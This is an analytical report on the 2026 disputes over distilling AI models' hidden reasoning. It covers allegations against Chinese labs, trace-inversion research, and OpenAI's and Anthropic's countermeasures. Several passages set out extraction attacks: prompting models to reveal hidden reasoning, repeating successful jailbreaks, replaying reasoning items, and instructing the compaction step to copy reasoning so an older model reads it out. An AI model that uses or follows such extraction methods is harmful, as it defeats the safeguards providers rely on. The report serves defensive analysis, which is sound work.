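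One company, which Anthropic does not name in this context, tested more than 12,000 ways of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company then ran a larger campaign with the ones that had worked. Blocking most attempts is therefore not very reassuring when an attacker can keep trying and then repeat its successes.

### The American advisory and China's answer

The US government had been moving towards a formal accusation since the spring. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Kratsios warned federal agencies that mostly China-based groups were using proxy accounts to copy American models. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory AA26-251a, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun. Anthropic's September list has the same companies except StepFun,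 plus Xiaomi and SenseTime.

NSA, CISA and FBI describe the companies as taking restricted functions and capabilities from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They list reasoning extraction among the more advanced tactics, but the totals in their executive summary do not separate it from the extraction of ordinary outputs. The agencies give the number of exchanges only as "millions", while the figures in Anthropic's September report alone add up to about 190 million.

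The agencies go further than the AI companies by saying that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and that distillation is the core of the rivals' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, though the summary gives no figures for either. Intelligence agencies may have evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. But both companies share information with the government, so the advisory may partly repeat their own reports and shouldn't be counted as fully independent confirmation.

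The next day, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and accused the US of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry also rejected the allegations.

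The charge of a double standard has some substance. Interconnects recounts that in a court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology, and he answered "Partly". Several AI experts quoted by Shen also pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted, so copying it may not be theft of intellectual property. These are good arguments against treating all distillation as a crime, but they don't address the more specific allegations about stolen credit cards, fake accounts and the recovery of text that a provider had encrypted.

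### A test on Kimi K3

All the accusations so far come from American AI companies or the US government. Panfilov and colleagues ran the only outside test. They had recovered real Claude traces, so they could check whether another company's model behaved as if it had seen similar text.

Panfilov and colleagues placed the opening of a trace from Claude Opus 4.8 at the start of Kimi K3's output, as if K3 had written it, and let K3 continue. They found that both K3's subsequent reasoning and its visible answer shifted towards Claude's style. They saw no comparable effect in other models, such as Inkling.

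This is what would happen if Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's reasoning, because training on many such traces makes a model more likely to continue a Claude-like opening in a Claude-like way. Any language model may imitate the text it is given to some extent, but the result for Inkling suggests that ordinary imitation does not fully explain this.

K3 could have learned the style from other sources, though. People post Claude's answers online, Anthropic displayed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and Moonshot could have used a dataset that someone else had built. K3 may also just follow unfamiliar styles more readily than other models do. To check, researchers could start K3 on traces from GPT and Gemini too. If it drifted towards their styles just as strongly, the result would be weak evidence of a link to Claude in particular.

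The test fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot was extracting Claude's reasoning, and the two together are more persuasive than either alone. But the test can't show that Moonshot broke any rules to get the text, and it has no bearing on OpenAI's accusation, because the trace came from Claude. It also measures only style, so K3 could have copied Claude's way of writing without getting better at mathematics or programming.

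### The case that distillation helps a lot

Since 2022, the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, presents distillation as one way Chinese companies get around these restrictions. To make training examples, a strong model has to write billions of tokens, which takes a lot of computing power. If Claude writes them, the work runs on American servers and the Chinese company can save its own chips for training. The examples may also be better than any its own model could produce.

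Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* makes a similar argument for sanctions. It cites an estimate that the US has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, yet Chinese models have been only about seven months behind on average since 2023. Distillation could help explain the small gap, but so could good engineering, smuggled chips or rented foreign data centres. The article describes Chinese companies using the last two.

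CNAS's most concrete evidence is the volume of text. Nathan Lambert had estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. CNAS compares this with the entire supervised fine-tuning dataset for DeepSeek's R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even divided among the three accused companies, the total would be larger than R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude".

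That is an overstatement. On Lambert's estimate, an equal third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times the size of R1's dataset. The companies also took very unequal amounts. Applying Lambert's assumption to each company separately gives:

| Company (February report) | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |
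| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |

CNAS also argues that the companies are competent firms in a fierce market, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to put so much effort into something that wasn't worthwhile. This is reasonable, but a company that gets access cheaply, through shared subscriptions or accounts opened with stolen cards, doesn't need a large benefit to justify the effort.

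The remaining evidence is more indirect. A Fudan University researcher said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS reads as a reference to distillation. A former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice was widespread. China also has fewer firms that sell expert-written training data, so its AI companies may need a substitute more. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its September report gives no scores.

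### The case for doubt

Lambert agrees that distillation is a shortcut to more computing power, and thinks getting access to a forbidden API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. He also thinks distillation can bring a company very large gains in a skill if it hasn't yet built its own training process for that skill. But he doubts that distillation is "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese companies achieve after the initial training of their models.

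One reason is that another model's outputs are hard to use well. Researchers have often found that training on examples from a particular teacher model unexpectedly makes the student model worse. A company therefore needs skilled people and many experiments to benefit from a large collection of Claude's answers, and those people deserve some of the credit for the resulting model.

His stronger argument is that another model's text can't replace the attempts a student model has to generate and learn from in reinforcement learning. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. As companies rely more on reinforcement learning, distillation should account for less of what their models can do.

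CNAS's partial answer is that distilled examples make reinforcement learning more productive. A student that starts out stronger solves more of the practice problems, so it has more successes to learn from. American models can also grade the attempts, as Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude do. OpenAI's experiment offers some support for both sides. Raw reasoning still gave a student an advantage after reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning itself gave it a larger one.

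Lambert was also responding to figures from February, when he could reasonably call the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges "negligible". Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks, about 80 times as many. At the lengths Lambert assumed, that would be 121 to 303 billion tokens. Some of these exchanges were customers' requests that DeepSeek passed on, so the usable training data could be far smaller. Still, the volume is no longer a good reason to doubt that the exchanges help DeepSeek.

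Neither side can directly measure how much distillation helps. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and each training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on more abstract puzzles, which could be because programming and science are easier to distill or because Chinese companies chose to spend their limited resources on useful skills.

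The participants also have interests in the answer. Anthropic supports chip controls, and argues that Chinese progress looks like a failure of those controls only if people overlook distillation. Lambert helps build open models that depend on distillation and would suffer if governments restricted it. On the published evidence, distillation has probably helped Chinese companies catch up faster in some skills, especially programming and tool use. There isn't enough evidence to say that it explains most of their progress, although the American agencies' description of it as the "core" of the companies' strategy suggests that it does.

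Cutting off distillation could also make rivals stronger in the long run. Lambert relays an argument from the investor Kevin Xu that companies which depend on copying the leaders never learn the techniques they would need to overtake them. If they could no longer copy, they would fall behind at first but might become stronger competitors later. This is speculative, and it assumes that companies can't distill and develop their own methods at the same time. MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek all seem capable of doing both.

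Almost all of this debate is about distillation in general, and nobody has published an estimate of what hidden reasoning added. The best clue is what the companies did. Moonshot and DeepSeek could already collect millions of ordinary answers, but according to Anthropic they still built systems to recover the hidden traces, so they presumably expected the traces to be worth the extra work. Alibaba, which ran the largest campaign, settled for reasoning that Claude would write in its visible answers.

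## Can a rival distill a model without its raw reasoning?

Even if OpenAI's raw reasoning had never leaked, a rival could still have paid for the outputs every customer gets, including the model's answers, its reasoning summaries, its commands to the customer's software, and its assessments of another model's work. Researchers have trained student models on all of these. For short maths and science problems, a rival can also have its own model write the missing reasoning. But most of the student models in these experiments were small, and it is much less clear that a strong rival could gain a frontier model's best skills this way.

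### How trace inversion works

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, introduced trace inversion, which means training a model to write plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and, optionally, a summary. The method has four steps:

1. The rival collects an open reasoning model's traces and answers for a set of public questions. Another model shortens each trace into an imitation of the summaries that commercial APIs return.
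2. The rival trains an inversion model to reproduce each trace from the question, the answer and the imitation summary.
3. The rival sends new questions to the closed model it wants to copy (the target), and the inversion model writes a trace to go with each answer and summary that comes back.
4. The rival fine-tunes a student on these traces, each followed by the target's answer.

The loss in step 2 is:

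L = −Σ log p(r_t | x, a, s, r_<t)

Here r is the open model's trace, x the question, a the answer and s the summary. A student's loss on raw reasoning has the same form but omits a and s, because the student has to reason before it has an answer. The inversion model's task is easier because it is given the answer and only has to connect the question to it.

For the counting problem whose answer was 41, the inversion model would receive the question, the answer and a summary mentioning that the overlap is subtracted twice. From these it could work out 33 + 20 − 12 and write down the steps. It could not recover the original reasoning's first answer, 47, though it might make up a different mistake, since the open traces it learned from contain many. The student can learn from correct steps whether or not the target took them.

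### How closely the traces match

Researchers can only compare an inverted trace with the original if the original is public, so Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1 as a test target. In the March 2026 version of their paper, R1's true traces averaged 6,131 tokens. The overlap scores below are out of 100:

| How the trace was produced | Average tokens | Overlap, ignoring order | Overlap, in the same order |
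|---|---|---|---|
| Asking an ordinary Qwen model to write it | 979 | 35 | 18 |
| Inversion model trained on a weak reasoning model's traces | 4,972 | 53 | 25 |
| Inversion model trained on R1's traces | 5,767 | 58 | 29 |

Training clearly helps, but it doesn't account for all of the overlap. Any two solutions to the same problem share many numbers and technical terms, which raises the score that ignores order. DeepSeek had also already trained the weak reasoning model on R1's output, so the model wrote somewhat like R1 from the start. OpenAI's raw reasoning, with its missing words and broken grammar, might be harder to imitate from open traces.

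A model's final answer seems to carry some information about how that model reasons, though the measured effect is modest. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, trained one inversion model on traces from four open model families. They then used it to reconstruct a model's reasoning twice, once from that model's own answer and once from another model's answer to the same problem. A judge model preferred the reconstruction from the model's own answer 57% to 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 61% for MiMo, a family left out of the training.

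### What students learned from inverted traces

Zhang and colleagues also attacked a commercial model. Their first version used GPT-5 mini and the revised one uses GPT-5.4 mini, so accounts of the two versions give different scores. The revised results for one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were:

| Training text | MATH500 (%) | JEEBench (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
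| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Inverted traces and answers, using R1 to train the inversion model | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| Inverted traces and answers, using the weak model instead | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

MATH500 consists of competition mathematics problems, JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics at the level of an Indian entrance exam, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

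Training on inverted traces raised the student's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 43.7%, a gain of 15.4 points. Training on answers and summaries instead lowered the score to 1.6%, so the untrained student is the fairer baseline. OpenAI's summary-trained student shows that a competent developer can get far better results from summaries.

The last row of the table weakens the claim that this method steals the target's ability. R1's traces, which are freely available, also brought the student to 43.7%. They were better for programming and about 4 points worse on MATH500. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did better with R1's traces on both MATH500 and JEEBench. So these students could have gained most of their improvement from R1, without GPT-5.4 mini.

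Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests. They expect inversion to be most useful when the target is much stronger than any model the rival can learn from openly. The row for the weak model is closer to that situation. The student did much better there when trained on inverted traces than on the weak model's own traces, which had left it at 19.7% on JEEBench. But compared with no training, the inverted traces raised its scores by only 2.0 points on MATH500 and 3.3 on JEEBench, and lowered its programming score by 3.3 points.

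The experiment with R1 as the target is more favourable to inversion, and it includes the comparison with true traces. These are the results with summaries and the weak model, for the cases where true traces raised a student's score by more than a point:

| Student and test | Untrained (%) | Inverted traces (%) | True traces (%) | Share of the true traces' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, JEEBench | 28.3 | 36.3 | 43.7 | 52% |
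| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 28.9 | 30.9 | 33.2 | 47% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 42.1 | 50.2 | 59.6 | 46% |
| Llama, JEEBench | 16.6 | 24.2 | 23.8 | 106% |

Inverted traces thus gave about half the benefit of true ones in three cases and all of it in the fourth. On LiveCodeBench, Llama got worse with either kind of trace. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the mathematical style of the reasoning is poorly suited to programming. With GPT-5.4 mini as the target, Llama's score on a set of short programming tasks rose from 20.7% to 51.2% when they kept only the answers in the programming examples, without the inverted reasoning.

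Shen and colleagues report an even better result, with reconstructions beating true traces in 10 of 12 comparisons on school mathematics, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Four of those wins came on the science test, GPQA, where every student scored below 20%, worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Those four should probably not count, which leaves six wins out of eight. The students also had only 1.5 billion parameters, and small students often learn poorly from long, untidy reasoning. Cleaner reconstructions may have been easier for them to learn from without containing more of the teacher's skill.

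They also tested a current OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the teacher. The student model scored 27.2% on school mathematics before training, 42.8% after training on Luna's visible answers, and 51.8% when reconstructed reasoning was added to those answers. The visible answers alone accounted for more than 60% of the total gain. They include the solution steps, so a student model can learn far more from them than from a bare final answer such as "41".

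Hiding the summaries as well would not help OpenAI much. In the attack on GPT-5.4 mini that used R1's traces to train the inversion model, removing the summaries cut the Qwen student's score by about 4 points on MATH500 and 2 on JEEBench.

The method is also cheap. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini at $173.28, or less than 2 cents each. At GPT-5.6 Sol's September prices, the same number of tokens would cost about $770 to $920. The rival also has to run its own inversion model, but unlike with Xint's method, it pays OpenAI nothing extra for extraction. The queries are ordinary questions, so only their number or pattern could expose the rival.

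### The danger of working backwards from an answer

An inversion model sees the answer before it writes the reasoning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that reasoning written this way can harm a model trained on it. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems normally, then gave it the correct answers and asked for reasoning that led to them. They kept only reasoning that ended in the right answer and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

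The copy trained on normal solutions scored 95.1% on MATH500, almost exactly what the model had scored before. The other copy scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%, and on programming tasks the gap was about 9 points.

When the model could see the answer, it often stated the answer near the beginning and then justified it. The student picked up this habit, which is useless when nobody supplies the answer. In the solutions that stated the answer early, Lee and colleagues deleted only the line where it first appeared. Retraining on the edited text recovered 83% of the lost accuracy. Telling the model to derive the answer before stating it also removed most of the accuracy loss.

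This doesn't refute trace inversion, because Lee and colleagues tested a model that was simply asked to rationalise. A trained inversion model learns from real traces, which were written without knowing the answer in advance, so it may learn to write as if it didn't know either. Shen and colleagues' results support this. For all four teachers they tested, their trained model's reconstructions gave a larger average improvement than reasoning that much bigger models wrote on request. DeepSeek's reported practice of giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine the reasoning is closer to the method that did harm in Lee and colleagues' test.

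The student's starting strength matters. Lee and colleagues' main student already scored 95% on MATH500, so new reasoning could help it only a little, while bad reasoning could hurt it a lot. The students in the successful inversion experiments started at 71%, 42% and 15% on the same test. A company like Moonshot or DeepSeek would be training a student more like Lee and colleagues', on problems much harder than those in MATH500. These experiments don't show whether inverted traces would improve such a model, which is the question that matters most for OpenAI.

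### Records of tool use

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested agents. Much of what an agent does is visible to the customer, whose software has to read each command to run it. Hiding the raw reasoning conceals only the thinking between steps.

Suppose a model fixing a program changes a line, sees the tests fail again, undoes the change and opens a different file. A summary of its reasoning might leave out the failed attempt, but the record of its commands includes it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that keeping a failed decision together with its correction can show a student model how to find and repair a mistake.

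Such records are already common training material. For example, *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compares student models trained on the work of four teachers, including the closed model Claude Opus 4.6.

A rival can also reconstruct the missing reasoning. *CoT-Factory* (2026) does for agents roughly what trace inversion does for single questions. Its model takes a task's history and the teacher's next action and generates reasoning that could connect them. A student with 4 billion parameters trained on this reasoning completed 26.96% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 28.46% when trained on the teacher's original reasoning. This gap of only 1.5 points is the best evidence so far that reconstruction works beyond short problems. But both versions failed at more than 70% of the tasks, so the result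 is weak evidence about the hardest ones, where the original reasoning might matter more.

*CoT-Proxy* (2026) trains student models without the teacher's raw reasoning. The students already reason well on single questions but do poorly on long tasks. They learn from the teacher's actions, with the space for reasoning left empty. A second term in the loss keeps them close to their original behaviour so that they don't forget how to reason. The researchers also tried adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning, and they demonstrated both versions on GPT-5.6 Luna using only what its API returns. This method would suit a Chinese company that has a good reasoning model and mainly wants to make it a better agent.

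In OpenAI's own experiment, though, raw reasoning still beat summaries on long security tasks when the budget was large. Hiding the reasoning therefore probably slows down a rival that wants those skills, but it doesn't hide the commands themselves.

Even with more of the teacher's reasoning to copy, a student model makes different mistakes from its teacher and ends up in situations that the teacher's records don't cover. The survey describes a shift towards getting the teacher's guidance on the student's own attempts, which the teacher can give by grading them.

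### Gradings and imitation without grades

A rival can check the answer to a maths problem automatically, but not the quality of a research plan or an explanation. It can have a stronger model mark these, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. For example, the marking scheme for a bug report might give 5 points for finding the cause, 3 for a safe repair and 2 for a clear explanation. An attempt that finds the cause and explains it clearly but proposes a risky repair would score 7 out of 10.

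Reinforcement learning needs only the grade, so hiding the grader's reasoning makes no difference. A rival can also ask for corrections. The Frontier Model Forum describes distillers who submit a piece of reasoning and have the target model criticise and improve it, so the corrected reasoning appears in the visible reply. Hiding the target's own reasoning doesn't protect the grades or the corrections, because customers who ask for them have to be able to read them.

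A rival can even build a grader from ordinary answers. Baseten's *Distillation without the dark* describes a small test of a method from Microsoft Research. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student gets a higher reward the more its answers resemble the teacher's. Both keep training, so the student can't keep using the same trick for long. Baseten, which sells computing for AI training, used about 20,000 answers from GPT-5.2 to train a student with 4 billion parameters in roughly ten hours. GPT-4o rated this student above one that had only copied the answers, but below GPT-5.2. This is weak evidence, because a model can learn to sound like GPT-5.2 without being able to solve the same problems.

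Training on grades also can't give a student model a method that it never tries. If all its attempts at a hard security task fail in the same way, the rival still needs examples of how a better model does the task, and the raw reasoning would be the most detailed example.

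## What did OpenAI and Anthropic change, and does it close the gap?

On 23 October, OpenAI fixed the flaw Xint had used, but it has not disclosed how. It could have made the compaction step refuse to copy reasoning, filtered the step's output, or stopped other models from reading that output. Customers did not have to change their software, which is weak evidence against the last option. That option would have broken programs that switch models mid-task, but there may be few of those.

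Much more is public about the defences in GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November and explained three days later. In OpenAI's own tests, the defences nearly eliminated the extraction of reasoning, but they are less certain to stop another attack like Xint's.

### What OpenAI added in November

OpenAI trains the model to recognise and refuse requests for its raw reasoning, using past successful attacks as examples. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also trains it to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation. These requests can look alike, since a student and someone trying to distil the model may both ask how it got its answer.

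Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, provide a second check. One screens customer inputs for extraction attempts, and another screens the model's outputs for leaked reasoning. The output classifier also covers tool calls, since customers can read them.

OpenAI also introduced binding. GPT-6.2's reasoning now works only with the conversation history that produced it. OpenAI has not published the cryptography, but Panfilov and colleagues describe the general approach, which uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text. Suppose the model writes reasoning r after a conversation h. The server encrypts r together with the fingerprint H(h). When the item comes back with a conversation h′, the server uses r only if:

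H(h′) = H(h)

Changing one letter of an earlier message changes the fingerprint, and the server then drops the reasoning that came after that message. Green's replays and the Stolen Thoughts method both moved reasoning into a different conversation, so this check would have stopped them.

The fingerprint check might not have stopped Xint. A customer can request compaction at the end of a conversation without changing anything before it, so the fingerprints would still match. OpenAI also prevents older, less protected model families from reading newer models' reasoning. That rule would have blocked the last step of Xint's method, but only if it also applies to reasoning inside a compaction item. It is also unclear whether the output checks cover compaction items, because the published account of them mentions only answers and tool calls.

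OpenAI calls its measures "defenses that reinforce one another". Suppose that refusal training, the check on requests and the check on outputs each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same unusual wording gets past all three, the share of attacks that succeed could be close to one in ten. Binding is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so clever wording can't bypass it.

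### What OpenAI's test measured

OpenAI had six AI models attack its system and change their approach in response to what they saw. They had only the information an outside customer would have. Their average success rates were:

| Reasoning they tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, launch safeguards (%) | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0 | 0.2 | 270-fold |
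| From the current request | 22.9 | 0.9 | 25-fold |

The 54% is remarkable because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after the August block, which evidently left other routes open. The test may have included compaction, but 日本時事新聞 does not report whether the attackers could use it, so we can't tell whether the 0.2% includes attacks like Xint's.

Reasoning from earlier requests is now harder to extract than reasoning from the current one, a reversal of the previous pattern. Binding probably explains much of this, since it restricts where a customer can send old reasoning. It does nothing when a customer asks the model to reveal its thinking in the same request, so OpenAI has to rely on refusals and classifiers in that case.

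The model and the safeguards changed together, so the test can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. General resistance to manipulation doesn't obviously explain it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the new models' refusals after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI has begun adding some of the new safeguards to the older GPT-6 Astra, and testing that model with all of them would separate the two effects.

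An average of 0.2% could also mean that every attack works once in 500 tries, or that one attack in 500 works every time and the rest never work. A distiller would much prefer the second case, because it could find the working attack and repeat it, as Anthropic says one unnamed company did with Claude.

An attack that rarely works would cost a distiller far more than a reliable one. GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper than its predecessor, which would put it at about $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Having it read a 10,000-token trace once would cost 8 cents. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, a distiller would need 500 attempts per trace on average, or about $40. A set of 800,000 traces would cost around $33 million and take 400 million attempts, which OpenAI could hardly overlook. With one reliable attack, each trace would cost less than a dollar, and the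 whole set about $700,000. Discounts for repeated input would reduce the $33 million, but it would still be far more than $700,000.

OpenAI recommends that other developers keep a record of successful attacks and retry them whenever they update their defences. This is sensible and would catch an old flaw that a new feature reopens, but it can't find an attack nobody has thought of. Outsiders discovered replay, Stolen Thoughts and compaction smuggling, so an independent test of GPT-6.2 would be more reassuring than another internal one.

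### What Anthropic changed, and what it cost

Anthropic published its own defences on 12 October, two weeks before Xint's announcement, and wrote that "early evidence" suggested distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific version, that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower". So the figure is about reasoning tokens and doesn't show that distillers also collected fewer ordinary answers or gradings.

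Anthropic's figure is more relevant than OpenAI's to what rivals obtain because it comes from watching real distillers rather than from a test. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers found a method it didn't detect, measured extraction would fall even though they were still collecting traces. According to 日本時事新聞, the figure also covers only Anthropic's own platform, and customers can use Claude through other cloud companies.

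Even a 99% reduction may leave distillers with a useful number of traces. If they had been collecting 800,000 in a given period, they would still get between 8,000 and 80,000 after a reduction of 90% to 99%. That is fewer than DeepSeek used to train its student models, but many more than the 1,000 examples used in s1.

The fullest account of the measures is by 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It describes restrictions on who can use old reasoning:

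- With Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August cannot edit the conversation history.
- Older Claude models cannot read newer models' reasoning.
- Only the organisation that requested Sonnet 5.5's reasoning can send it back.

The first rule applies only to new accounts, though Anthropic says that some developers had to update their existing software. Presumably older accounts can still edit history, so a distiller might try to buy or steal one. The third rule would prevent a stranger from using reasoning found in a public log. Binding the reasoning to the conversation alone might not prevent this, because the log also contains the conversation.

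Anthropic also uses a classifier with two stages to block extraction attempts. It says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. That is low for a chatbot, but agents make many requests. If each request had a 0.1% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, an agent making 250 requests would have a 22% chance of at least one interruption:

1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 0.22

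This is an upper estimate, because the true rate is below 0.1% and wrong blocks probably cluster in a few unusual kinds of work. People who do that work would be wrongly blocked more often than the average suggests. OpenAI's November post doesn't give an equivalent figure for honest requests blocked. Without one, its 0.2% attack success rate is harder to judge, because a system can reach a very low rate by refusing too much.

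On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with an error rate under 0.1%. When blocked requests were free, a distiller could test thousands of approaches and pay only for the ones that worked. But legitimate customers now pay for requests that these safeguards block by mistake. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also face tighter usage limits.

许 reports that Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away distillers whose usage amounted to trillions of tokens. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Anthropic pointed out that distillers are paying customers, so a provider makes more money in the short run by doing nothing. That is a good reason to doubt that every provider will defend its models equally well, and a distiller needs only one strong model with weak defences.

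Anthropic also found that a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. This 8.6-point gap is close to the gaps OpenAI found on security tasks after reinforcement learning. The student trained on summaries still reached 89% of the other's score, so even perfect protection of the raw reasoning would have left a distiller with most of that performance, though the student may have had some of it before distillation.

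### Can any step that reads the reasoning leak it?

Xint warned that other steps on the server could leak reasoning in the same way, according to The Hacker News, and this seems right. The most important is the next turn of an ordinary conversation, when the model generates a reply using both its earlier reasoning and a new message from the customer. OpenAI can't remove that step without discarding the model's reasoning between turns.

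But some steps that "could leak" are much riskier than others. A step can leak only if the customer can influence what it writes and read the result, directly or through another model. A classifier that monitors raw reasoning is fairly safe because it may return nothing to the customer except a refusal. The model that writes reasoning summaries is more exposed because customers read its output. They can't instruct it directly, but their questions affect the reasoning it summarises. Compaction was worse than either because customers could tell it what to write and then have an older model read out the result.

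Xint's argument is therefore most useful for checking new features. Any feature that continues, divides or shortens a conversation could have the same flaw as compaction unless OpenAI applies its restrictions to the text itself, whatever kind of item contains it.

### Comparing the possible designs

OpenAI could have protected the reasoning in several other ways, and each would inconvenience somebody:

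| Design | What it prevents | What could still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind reasoning to its conversation | Replay in another conversation | Reasoning requested in the original conversation | Developers must stop editing history |
| Apply model restrictions to compaction items too | Reading the text through a weaker model | Reasoning that the original model agrees to reveal | Customers can't switch models as freely |
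| Store reasoning on the server | Customers moving encrypted items around | Reasoning requested in the stored conversation | Conflicts with zero data retention |
| Give compaction fixed instructions | Direct requests to copy reasoning | Reasoning copied because of text elsewhere in the conversation | Customers can't say which details to keep |
| Compact only the visible text | Leaks of raw reasoning through compaction | Reasoning revealed in ordinary replies | Long tasks lose earlier thinking |

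Panfilov and colleagues trace the problem to the decision to hide reasoning from customers while leaving them to store it. Storing it on the server would have prevented Green's replays, because he would have had no item to replay. The amount of data is manageable, at roughly 40 kilobytes for a 10,000-token trace, but storing it would conflict with the promise to customers with zero data retention. OpenAI could ask them to accept storage for an hour, but that would weaken the promise, and an agent that waited overnight for approval would still lose its reasoning.

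Storing the reasoning on OpenAI's servers would not necessarily have stopped Xint, though. If the compaction step still followed the customer's instructions, it could copy the stored reasoning just as easily. The customer would then need another model to continue the conversation and read out the copy, so OpenAI would still have to restrict which models could continue it.

Taking away customers' control over compaction also may not stop them from influencing it. The model has to read the conversation to shorten it, and the customer wrote much of that conversation, so the customer can put instructions there even if OpenAI offers no separate field for instructions.

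Compacting only the visible text would be much safer, because the compaction step can't leak reasoning it never receives. OpenAI hasn't published a test of how much this would reduce performance.

Extending the model restrictions to compaction items looks like the best tradeoff, because it affects only customers who switch models partway through a task. OpenAI could also compare the compacted text with the raw reasoning, since its server has both in readable form, and reject compacted text that repeats long passages of the reasoning. That comparison would miss thoroughly reworded reasoning, so it would work better as an extra check than as the only one.

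### What developers have to change

Binding has already created work for developers. Southern (2026) notes in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that OpenAI's guide to the new models warns of an API change for edited history. Many agents edit history for ordinary reasons, such as replacing old messages with a summary, cutting a long tool result to the useful lines, or changing a setting halfway through. According to 日本時事新聞, the server now discards the reasoning after any such change. The model has to think again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse.

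Suppose an agent has reasoned for 2,000 tokens at each of 30 steps, and its software then shortens the first tool result to save space. The server drops nearly 60,000 tokens of reasoning. Regenerating all of it would cost about $1.20 at GPT-5.6 Sol's September output price of $20 per million tokens. The model would rarely have to repeat everything, but even a tenth of that would add about $1,200 a day for a company running 10,000 such tasks daily.

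OpenAI advises developers to add new messages at the end and leave earlier ones unchanged. It recommends shortening conversations with its own compaction function, because the reasoning that follows then remains usable. OpenAI's *Changelog* and the developer page *GPT-6.2* still link to the compaction guide. OpenAI is thus relying on compaction, the function Xint exploited, to make binding tolerable for long tasks.

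This is defensible, because OpenAI can secure its own compaction step more easily than it can secure thousands of customers' programs. But it makes the function harder to restrict later. It also ties developers more closely to OpenAI, because they can't use encrypted compaction items with Claude, Gemini or any other provider's models, as they could with readable summaries they wrote themselves.

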